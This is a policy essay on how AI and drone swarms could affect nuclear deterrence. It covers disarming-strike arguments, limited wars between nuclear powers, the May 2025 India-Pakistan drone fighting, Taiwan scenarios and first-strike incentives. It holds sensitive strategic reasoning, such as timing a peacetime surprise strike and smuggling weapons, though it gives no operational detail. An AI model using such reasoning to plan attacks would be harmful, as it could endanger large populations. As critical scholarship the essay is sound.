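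AI could improve missile defence by predicting missiles' paths, telling warheads from decoys and designing cheaper interceptors. But it would need data on what enemy decoys look like, and rivals could corrupt that data by behaving misleadingly in missile tests. They could also build more decoys, which often cost much less than interceptors, or use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a port. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. This would be extremely dangerous, but an attacker would have to be confident that nobody had done it.

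### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine showed that smuggled weapons could reach a great power's nuclear forces. In Operation Spider's Web, it launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia at bases for nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten, close to Singer's figure of a dozen.

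The attack left Russia's missile submarines, silos and mobile launchers untouched. These carry most of its long-range nuclear warheads, so Russia could still have retaliated on an enormous scale. It responded with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, but did not use nuclear weapons.

Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but its threats did not prevent the operation. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats this as evidence that nuclear deterrence isn't working. But Ukraine's raid was limited and was not an attempt to disarm Russia, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone would dare to attempt a disarming strike.

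The operation is better evidence of what cheap drones can do. They destroyed parked bombers thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and similar drones might also damage submarines in port or launchers in their garrisons. This capability helps an attacker that strikes without warning. The operation also supports Fearon's argument about smuggling, since a country that can smuggle in drones might be able to smuggle in a nuclear bomb.

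### The case that AI could defeat deterrence

Pimpale lists six requirements for a successful disarming strike. The attacker must stop the enemy from launching its missiles on warning, destroy its submarines, its mobile launchers and its silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that meeting these requirements has been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s.

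His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other adds. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence can't win a spending competition. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

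Pimpale thinks such savings are possible because so much aerospace work is done at a desk. Research and development make up 28–48 percent of spending at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, and administration and sales another 21–22 percent. He also notes that a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

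If hardware became cheap enough, the leading country could cover the Earth with radar satellites to find launchers and the wakes of submarines. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow them. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might cut a strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then find it easier to break the nuclear taboo.

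In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale writes that the best time to attack would be during peacetime, because most submarines would be in port and Russian and Chinese launchers would be in their garrisons. If only three submarines were at sea, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding each would find them all 86 percent of the time, much more often than it would find all of 12. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before the defender's leaders could assess the warning and order a response. About 100,000 interceptors in space would shoot down missiles launched by any surviving forces.

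Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could disable nuclear arsenals. (They use OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) If it could, they write, the first country to have it could demand tribute or annex territory, and its rivals might take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. For example, one might hide a stockpile of bombs in a remote place and threaten a detonation that could cause a nuclear winter. If it can't, winning the race to build AGI won't let a country rule the world, though it may help the winner in wars where nuclear threats are not credible.

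Pimpale's figures don't quite support his conclusion about cost. A tenfold reduction would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. Even tenfold savings would be difficult. Eliminating all research, development, administration and sales costs at the two launch companies would cut total spending by a factor of only two or three. To reach tenfold savings, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, including materials and physical work, by two-thirds to four-fifths.

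Pimpale expects large savings there too, since the remaining costs include engineers' time and overpriced components. But if a country built 100,000 interceptors, the design cost per interceptor would be small, and most of the money would go toward making and launching them. Mass production would reduce those costs, but it would also make the rival's missiles and decoys cheaper.

Pimpale's case for finding submarines from space is also doubtful. Wakes are detectable only in certain conditions, lasers need clear weather, and Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat from space-based sensors. His argument about surprise is stronger. Fearon says nuclear forces are secure if their owners position them well, and a force that spends most of its time in port and garrison is not well positioned.

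### Whether countermeasures could arrive in time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's. They think second-strike capability will probably survive, but that there could be a dangerous period if a state turned AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapted.

Suppose the attacker needs T months to build a disarming force. The defender notices the project after N months and then needs C months to field a countermeasure. The defender is exposed for N + C − T months, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

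Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years. In the shortest case, T is 24 months. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors are hard to hide, and the defender might notice them after six months. If the defender needed another 12 months to build decoys and shelters, it would be ready six months before the attacker. If it relied instead on a new class of submarines that took ten years to build, it would be exposed for eight and a half years.

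Except for Pimpale's estimate, these times are invented, but they show why simple countermeasures matter. The quickest is to send more submarines to sea and move launchers out of their garrisons. That may take only days if the crews and vessels are ready, and it would remove the conditions that a peacetime surprise attack relies on. But a country can't easily keep everything on patrol for years, because submarines need repairs and crews need rest.

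Pimpale replies that a country with better AI could defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. This may be true in a contest between two pieces of software, but it is less convincing when the countermeasure is a tunnel or a few hundred extra trucks. The attacker would also have to defeat every countermeasure and know that it had done so. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of defeating each of five countermeasures, it would have only a 77 percent chance of defeating them all.

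A sudden advance in software would be harder for rivals to counter. If a new AI system could find submarines or launchers in data that the United States already collected, rivals would see no new satellites or factories. They might not learn of the danger until after the system worked, if at all. The United States could secretly test the system by checking its predictions of when and where submarines would return to port, but it could not secretly rehearse sinking them all at once while destroying every silo and launcher.

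Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would start a nuclear war based on it. Most leaders probably would not, but one who was less cautious, or who cared less about losing a few cities, might.

The size of the AI lead matters too. Pimpale's project would take two years. If China is four to eight months behind the United States, it would have AI as advanced as the project started with long before the project was finished, and could use it to design decoys and cheaper missiles. The danger is greater if AI research speeds up and the lead grows.

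Even countermeasures that preserved a country's ability to retaliate could make the world more dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that launchers that drive faster will have more accidents. A government that fears cyberattacks might also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, which would make retaliation more certain but give more people the power to start a nuclear war.

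## Limited wars between nuclear powers

Even if AI doesn't take away either side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China and the United States could still fight a war over Taiwan, because neither would have to conquer the other to win. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1988 that the "probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero" (quoted in Zatsepina, *Waltzing into uncertainty*, 2026). He may have been right about major war, but a threat of nuclear retaliation over something as small as an uninhabited island is hard to believe, because the other side could retaliate in turn.

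### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that protection from nuclear war could make smaller wars more likely. He wrote that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith 2021, *No paradox here*). The nuclear balance is stable here if a conventional war is unlikely to turn into an all-out nuclear one. Scholars call his argument the stability-instability paradox.

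For example, suppose a state would gain 1 from a border war and lose 1,000 from a nuclear war. If the border war has a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear, the expected loss from that risk is 10, so the state does not start the war. If the chance is only 0.01 percent, the expected loss is 0.1 and the border war may look worthwhile. Robert Jervis, another theorist of deterrence, doubted that leaders would reason this way, because an attacker could never be sure that the fighting would stay under control. The attacker in the example would not know whether the risk was 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

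The paradox is a problem for the sceptics because their third premise, that nuclear retaliation survives, is the condition under which Snyder expected more conventional fighting. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model with the same implication. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If AI made a disarming strike feasible, leaders might therefore avoid small wars they would otherwise have risked, although any war that did start would be far more dangerous.

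### Wrestling matches and auctions

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger wrestler can throw the other even if he cares less about winning. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk, so how much each side cares about winning matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

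The calculation used earlier for a disarming strike also gives the highest risk a state would accept. A state that gains V by prevailing instead of giving way, and loses N in a nuclear war, would accept any risk below V/(V + N). Suppose either side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A state that values the disputed island at 1 would run a risk of up to about 0.1 percent, and one that values it at 5 would go up to about 0.5 percent. The second state can keep raising the risk past the point where the first would give way, even if the first has much better drones. But both states are exposed to the risk, whichever one gives way. If the first state gives way only after the risk has reached 0.1 percent, there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that both would be ruined.

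Better weapons can still matter because they affect which side has to decide whether to escalate. If a drone swarm helps a state seize an island in two days, the other side must either accept the loss or do something more dangerous.

Powell combined the two contests in a 2015 model, which Bailo and Goldsmith used to predict when the paradox should appear. In the model, a state that commits more conventional force is more likely to win if the war stays limited, but also more likely to cause a nuclear war. Powell applies this to Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have disputed since 1947. India has the stronger army, but Powell argues that Pakistan cares more about Kashmir. India holds back from a full-scale counterattack because it might lead to nuclear war, which leaves Pakistan room for smaller attacks.

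Snyder and Powell both expect limited wars, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Snyder's account, states fight because the risk of escalation is low, whereas in Powell's account of Kashmir, Pakistan can fight a stronger India because a high risk of escalation restrains India. In Powell's model, precise drones could therefore put Pakistan at a disadvantage if they let India punish a small attack without coming close to nuclear war.

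### Statistical tests

Political scientists have tested these ideas by comparing pairs of states in which both, one or neither has nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, used all the pairs in the international system. He found that when both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply but they took more risks in lesser disputes, as the paradox predicts. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

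Rauchhaus's estimates implied that pairs of nuclear powers were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reproduced his results from his own data and code, and traced that figure to a computational error. Using methods they considered better, they found that pairs of nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs of states without nuclear weapons.

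Bell and Miller found little sign of extra low-level fighting between nuclear-armed states once they accounted for how often the same two states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. In a 2013 article for a London School of Economics blog, they gave reasons besides nuclear weapons why nuclear powers seldom fight each other. Conventional war between great powers is very costly anyway, and most nuclear powers are far apart.

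The table shows why this is hard to settle. It uses Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954–2010 and their conflict score, which is zero for a year without a military dispute and otherwise rises with that year's hostility and deaths.

| Pair of states | Pairs | Years of data, all pairs together | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has them | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
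| Both have them | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs have the highest average by far, but this does not mean that the weapons caused the conflict. States with dangerous rivals have more reason to build nuclear weapons, and most pairs without them, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Despite the high average, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs, including Britain and France, had no military disputes.

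There is also very little evidence about actual wars. Suppose nuclear weapons had no effect and each of these pairs had a one-in-1,000 chance of going to war each year. In 1,115 years of data, we would expect about one war and have a one-in-three chance of seeing none. A record with no wars, or only one, therefore can't show whether nuclear weapons prevent war, let alone whether they make it millions of times less likely.

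Bailo and Goldsmith tried to find a fairer comparison for each of three rivalries. They combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose record of conflict resembled the real pair's until both rivals had nuclear weapons, then compared the two records after that point. India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though there was little data on North Korea after its first nuclear test.

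Other researchers got different results by changing the comparison or the kind of conflict they counted. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* criticises Bell and Miller for pooling such different pairs and finds that other states are less likely to target a nuclear power in military disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found significantly more of it between nuclear powers. Neither result provides much evidence about a direct war between the United States and China. The statistics don't prove the paradox, but they give the sceptics no good reason to assume that nuclear weapons prevent limited wars.

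### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, in a war that killed more than 1,000 people. India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, even when its operations were going badly. Scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly attributes the restraint mainly to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* rejects that explanation. India's army chief said that the government wanted international support.

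In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought again, this time with drones. The conflict is the closest case to a drone war between great powers, although neither country is a great power as defined earlier. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the fighting from evidence that the two governments and social media had badly distorted.

On April 22, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and shortly after midnight on May 7 it struck nine sites there with cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery and drones. India said it had hit only terrorist infrastructure, and it avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan claimed it had shot down six Indian jets. The Stimson Center found evidence for up to four, and India said it had lost no pilots.

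The fighting could have stopped there, since each side could claim some success. But India said that Pakistan launched drones and missiles at 15 places the following night. Indian officials counted several hundred drone attacks by May 9. The drones did little damage, and the Indian press described many of them as basic and of poor quality, perhaps meant to clutter radar screens and reveal air defences.

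India answered on the morning of May 8 with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which it used against air-defence radars. It said that it had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's army had denied sending any drones, so India's reply looked to Pakistan's public like a new and unprovoked attack. Even Pakistanis who disbelieved the denial might have considered strikes on Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, an escalation after raids on much smaller Indian cities.

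Both sides sent more drones the next night. On May 9 the American vice president, J. D. Vance, called India's prime minister after intelligence reports alarmed officials in Washington. That night Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at India, and India attacked targets across Pakistan. The two countries accepted a ceasefire on May 10 after intense American diplomacy. They broke it within hours, but then it held.

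The drones probably helped contain the fighting in one way, by letting each government hit back without sending pilots over the border. No crewed aircraft appears to have crossed it during the four days. Fewer than 200 people died. More than 50 of them, and perhaps most, died in the firing along the Line of Control, much of it with mortars and artillery.

But drones also made it easy to continue the fighting. Pakistan could send hundreds and deny it, which it could hardly have done with jets. India's strikes on radars made Pakistan more vulnerable to Indian aircraft, so a limited response made a larger one easier. Two nights of drone attacks satisfied neither side, and the fighting grew until the United States intervened. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* describes much of it as improvised, which is a reason to doubt that the careful limits would always hold.

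India and Pakistan have since bought more drones. Reuters interviewed 15 officials, executives and analysts for an article carried by StratNews Global, *India Pakistan Drone Skirmishes Signal New Era in Regional Military Rivalry*. Two of them expected more drone attacks because small attacks don't risk soldiers' lives or provoke uncontrollable escalation. Amoha Basrur, of India's Observer Research Foundation, fears that this confidence could make cross-border strikes routine until one of them starts a larger war.

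### Losing machines instead of people

They disagree partly about how leaders react to losing a machine instead of a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether having a crew on board changed the response to a shootdown. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each half an hour to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

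All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. Those four preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," whereas one participant joked about sending Katunia a bill for the Predator.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the same three that had lost a crew was one in 35. The games alone can't show whether the teams reacted to the deaths or to the type of aircraft, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers and varied what happened to the pilot. On average, the officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than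 to the loss of a drone, even if the pilot had been rescued or captured.

The participants were all American and faced a fictional opponent that could not respond to their moves. Presidents may also care more about public opinion than officers do. Still, when Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

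These findings concern what happens after a state loses a drone. They do not show that drones make states less likely to use force in the first place, and there is evidence that drones make force more likely. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky. In the bargaining model, too, a state that loses less by fighting makes larger demands. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may also be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation.

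The total risk therefore depends on how many incidents there are as well as how dangerous each one is. If each of n incidents has an independent chance e of starting a war, the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose two rivals with crewed aircraft would have two shootdowns in a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of starting a war. The total risk of war is 19 percent. With drones, each shootdown might carry only a 1 percent risk. Ten shootdowns would bring the total to about 10 percent, and 30 would bring it to 26 percent. In this example, drones make war more likely if they cause more than about 20 shootdowns. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't tell from the experiments alone whether drones make war more or less likely overall.

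Lin-Greenberg accepts part of this objection in his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he finds that drones lead states to use force in more situations but that these clashes often don't escalate. He calls the temptation to use a seemingly cheap weapon a "moral hazard", and leaves open what will change when drones become more autonomous.

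The finding explains why a country may show restraint after losing a drone, but not why it would do so after drones had killed its people. A government that lost 200 sailors to a drone swarm would have little reason to care that nobody had been flying the drones.

### Taiwan

In a conflict over Taiwan, drones might fight other drones at first and then attack crowded ships. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Both countries plan to use large numbers of drones. The US Navy's "hellscape" concept would send swarms into the Taiwan Strait, and China has developed the Jiu Tian, a jet-powered drone that carries and launches smaller ones.

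Swarms would be most useful to an invader before the landing. China could send cheap drones to make Taiwan turn on its radars and use up its interceptors, much as Pakistan may have tried to do to India, and then attack the exposed defences with missiles. Other drones could search for Taiwan's mobile missile launchers while the invasion fleet crossed.

The defender has an easier target, because an invasion fleet has to cross more than 100 kilometres of open water. If China needed 60 of its 80 landing ships to reach the beaches, for example, Taiwan would only have to stop 21. Swarms of flying and floating drones might do this even if China had destroyed most of Taiwan's aircraft and large warships.

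The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that cheap drones will be enough for this. Ukraine has used them at sea with great success, but about half of the major Russian ships it destroyed were hit in port by cruise missiles. Two anti-ship missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A drone that can cross a long stretch of sea, resist jamming and carry a warhead large enough to sink a ship is no longer cheap, so Taiwan may not be able to replace lost drones as Ukraine does on land. Taiwan is also buying supersonic anti-ship missiles, which suggests it does not intend to rely on drones alone.

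Neither side can count on keeping an advantage in drones. The Diplomat argues that Beijing might want to attack before Taiwan's drone force is fully ready, which it expected in about 2025 or 2026. China had not invaded by early December 2026, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument. But China may have doubted its own readiness, or Taiwan's drones may have taken longer than expected.

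A temporary lead could also tempt Taipei and Washington to take political steps they had avoided, such as establishing formal diplomatic relations, while they believed their drones could defeat an invasion. Beijing might then see a choice between fighting at a disadvantage and losing Taiwan for good.

How far either side would go depends on how much it cares about the outcome. Bailo and Goldsmith's reading of Powell suggests that if forces around Taiwan were roughly equal and Beijing cared much more than Washington, nuclear weapons would leave the amount of conventional conflict the same or increase it. If both cared intensely, nuclear weapons would leave it the same or reduce it. American leaders therefore have a reason to convince Beijing that Taiwan matters greatly to them, but the commitments that would make this believable would also make backing down harder.

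A war might begin with a Chinese blockade enforced partly by drones. The United States might send its own drones to monitor the blockade, and each side might shoot down some of the other's. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that both governments could tolerate this for a while. They would find restraint much harder after a missile or a drone swarm hit a destroyer with 300 people on board. The United States might then attack the launchers and airfields on the Chinese mainland that threatened its other ships.

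Such an attack could lead to what Zatsepina calls inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but does not realise how threatening the other will find the action. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American swarm that destroyed DF-26 launchers to protect aircraft carriers would also destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders might not be able to tell whether the Americans meant to stop there. The war could also grow by accident, if a drone's software chose the wrong target, or deliberately, if the losing side decided to escalate.

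India and Pakistan had a powerful outsider to help them stop fighting. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would be one of the combatants, and no other country has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing.

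## The temptation to strike first in a crisis

Suppose American and Chinese forces are on alert around Taiwan and neither government wants a war. One might still attack if it thinks the other is about to, because whoever fires first can destroy the other's aircraft, missiles and drones before they leave the ground. The larger this first-strike advantage, the stronger the temptation to attack. An extreme advantage rules out a lasting settlement, and even a smaller one makes each side's suspicion of the other more dangerous.

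### When no settlement would hold

In the bargaining model used so far, A's chance of winning is the same whoever attacks first. Fearon also considers the case where that chance depends on who attacks first. Let A win with probability p₁ if it attacks first and p₂ if B does. As before, war costs A an amount a and B an amount b.

A can expect p₁ − a from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if it has at least that share of the territory. B can expect 1 − p₂ − b from attacking, so it will let A have at most p₂ + b. No division satisfies both states if

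p₁ − p₂ > a + b

No settlement will hold if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose war costs each side 0.1. If A has a 55 percent chance of winning when it attacks first and a 45 percent chance when B does, A insists on at least 0.45 and B concedes up to 0.55. That leaves a bargaining range half as wide as it would be without a first-strike advantage. If new weapons change the chances to 65 and 35 percent, A insists on at least 0.55 and B concedes at most 0.45, so no division satisfies both. An even split would still be better for both than a war they started at the same moment, but either could do better still by agreeing to the split and then attacking first.

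Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The threat of revenge doesn't help, because the victim may be dead. Powell (2006) adds that waiting works like a sudden shift in power, since it lets the rival attack first. In the example, A's chance of winning falls from 65 to 35 percent if it waits and B attacks.

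Weapons that only reduce an attacker's losses from fighting don't have this effect. If the odds stay even but those losses fall to 0.02, A insists on at least 0.48 and B concedes up to 0.52, so a narrow range of acceptable deals remains. Weapons that make total victory or total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may even discourage war because, as Fearon notes, states concerned above all with survival would fear such a war more.

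He argues that first-strike advantages seldom rule out peace by themselves, pointing out that European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. But a military revolution could create a large first-strike advantage within a few years, and a long peace under the old weapons would be weak evidence that peace could survive the new ones.

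Nuclear retaliation is a better reason to doubt that the condition will hold between great powers. The gain in A's chance of winning can't exceed 1, so the condition can't hold if the combined costs of war are greater than the value of the territory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a nuclear standoff, where an attacker needs a larger gain to justify striking if retaliation would do more damage. But if both governments expected a war over Taiwan to stay conventional, they might expect much lower costs.

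### A war that neither side wants

Fear can cause war even when both sides would keep a settlement if they trusted each other. Suppose each state can attack or wait. If both wait, each gets 0. A state that attacks a waiting rival gets −f, because even a successful attack takes lives and money. A state that waits while its rival attacks gets −s, and if both attack at once, each gets −m.

Let q be the chance, in one state's opinion, that its rival is about to attack. Waiting gives it −qs on average, while attacking gives it −(1 − q)f − qm. Attacking is therefore better only if

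q > f/(f + s − m)

This assumes that s is greater than m, meaning that a state loses less by attacking at the same time as its rival than by waiting to be attacked. Otherwise, fear of being attacked gives it no reason to attack. The table shows how new weapons might change the threshold.

| Case | f | s | m | Attacking is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new weapons | 50 | 100 | 90 | 83% |
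| Attacking a waiting rival costs less | 10 | 100 | 90 | 50% |
| Attacking at the same time costs less | 50 | 100 | 70 | 63% |
| Both changes | 10 | 100 | 70 | 25% |

An unprovoked attack is a mistake in every row, because a state that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and loses something by attacking. But with the new weapons, much less suspicion is enough to start a war. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other side is about to attack. With the old weapons, the leader would lose 40 on average by waiting and 66 by attacking, and so waits. With the new ones, the leader would still lose 40 by waiting but only 34 by attacking, and so attacks.

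*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

Fearon is sceptical of this kind of explanation too. If two governments both prefer peace and only need to reassure each other, he thinks they should be able to do so by talking. But a government planning an attack would offer the same reassurances.

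Baliga and Sjöström (2024) model this difficulty in *Causes of War*. In their model, there are two kinds of leader, and neither side can tell which kind it faces. A few leaders would attack whatever they expected their rival to do. The rest would prefer peace but would attack if they were sure their rival was going to.

Suppose 3 percent of possible leaders are determined aggressors. The most nervous of the others might attack when they face a 3 percent risk of being attacked, and if they make up another 5 percent, the risk rises to 8 percent. This may be enough to make some calmer leaders attack, which raises the risk again. Baliga and Sjöström show that under certain conditions this continues until every leader attacks, even if determined aggressors are very rare.

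One of those conditions is that any leader certain of being attacked would strike first. Secure nuclear forces make this less plausible, because a government that expects nuclear war to be equally ruinous whoever starts it has no reason to start one out of fear. Its rival therefore has less reason to fear an attack. The process can also stop if a slightly higher risk of being attacked would persuade too few leaders to strike first.

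If a state can't attack without mobilising first, it can reassure its rival by not mobilising. Baliga and Sjöström find that when aggressors are rare enough, the most peaceful leaders will take the risk of not mobilising. Drone swarms could make this signal harder to send. Satellites can detect an army gathering near a border, but not whether drones in a warehouse have received orders to attack.

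Governments may also misjudge what a show of strength will do. In an earlier model, presented in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2017), Baliga and Sjöström found that fear tends to provoke aggression when the losses from conflict are small and the gain from moving first is large. Otherwise, a tougher stance tends to make the other side more cautious. If drones allowed effective surprise attacks with small losses, a deployment that would once have deterred an enemy might provoke it to attack.

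### What can go wrong for the attacker

In the table, everyone knows what losses a first strike would bring. A real attacker would have to guess, because a large conventional strike, like a disarming one, can't be rehearsed against the enemy. The plan might depend on thousands of drones finding their targets within the same hour, and on cyberattacks disabling radars whose software the enemy had changed the week before.

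The attacker also couldn't rule out enemy malware in its own networks, even if a search found nothing. AI could help the attacker find such malware, but it could also help the enemy hide it.

These doubts raise f, the loss from attacking a rival that would have waited. Suppose the new weapons are in use and an attack brings a loss of 10 if it goes to plan, but has a one-in-four chance of going wrong and bringing a loss of 90. The average loss is then 30, and the threshold rises from 25 to 50 percent. If other countries were likely to help the victim and this added another 15, the threshold would be 60 percent.

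The danger of turning outsiders against the attacker affected German policy in 1914. According to Fearon, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that if Germany looked like the aggressor, it would lose Social Democratic support at home and turn British opinion more firmly against it. Military reasons for attacking early became important only late in the crisis and competed with these political concerns to the end. China would face a similar problem if it considered striking American bases in Japan first, because it would also be attacking Japanese territory.

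States that start wars often lose them. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the initiators won 55 percent of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, but only 33 percent of the 23 since 1945. These figures include wars started for reasons other than fear, and they don't show whether the losers would have done better to wait. But they are a reason to doubt a general's promise that attacking first will bring victory.

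Hidden malware can increase the temptation to strike first as well as reduce it. A commander who discovers an intrusion may conclude that the enemy is preparing to attack and that his weapons won't work if he waits. If this raises the loss from waiting for the blow from 100 to 130 in the case where f is 30, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 percent. The intrusion doesn't have to be planned. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" an enemy's strategic networks during a crisis.

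### Vulnerable swarms and shorter warnings

A drone swarm that is powerful in the air can be almost helpless in storage. Suppose A and B each have 10,000 identical drones, and A's missiles destroy 3,000 of B's in their warehouses. By Lanchester's square law, A's force is then about twice as strong as B's (10,000² against 7,000²). If the two swarms fought to the end, A would win with about 7,100 drones left. B could have won by the same margin if it had fired first.

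An even contest thus becomes very unequal, as the first-strike condition requires. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers showed that small drones can do similar damage to expensive aircraft on the ground. States could therefore use swarms hidden near an enemy's bases to attack first, and would have reason to fear that the enemy will do the same.

The speed of AI-assisted warfare could add to the pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers a government that fears it could lose a conventional war before it has time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warheads land, or it might authorise officers in advance to fire without further orders. Either policy would help ensure retaliation but leave less time to find out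 whether an attack was real.

AI might also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose enemy missiles take ten minutes to arrive and human analysts need four minutes to identify them. Leaders then have six minutes to decide. If AI could identify the missiles in one minute, they would have nine. The benefit depends on whether the AI is right and on what leaders do with the extra time. If both sides use faster analysis to launch faster attacks, they may have less time than before.

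Horowitz is unconvinced that AI will soon make nuclear forces vulnerable. He expects an attacker to "think twice" about striking mobile launchers because so much could go wrong.

### Who would automate nuclear weapons

Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems. A country that expects its weapons to survive has time to check a warning and little reason to let a machine launch them. One that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first few minutes of an attack may accept a higher risk of accidents to make retaliation more certain.

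He thinks this makes North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more likely than the United States to be tempted by automation. Russia may be tempted too, because its conventional forces are weaker than America's and it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2016, the head of the American command responsible for nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21.

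Dictators may have an additional reason to automate. Horowitz points out that they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse to carry out a nuclear order. An automated system would depend on fewer people obeying. But leaders of all kinds usually want to control when their nuclear weapons are used, and generals want systems that work. No massive nuclear attack has ever happened, so developers would have to train the AI on simulations. An enemy could also try to corrupt the data or hack the system.

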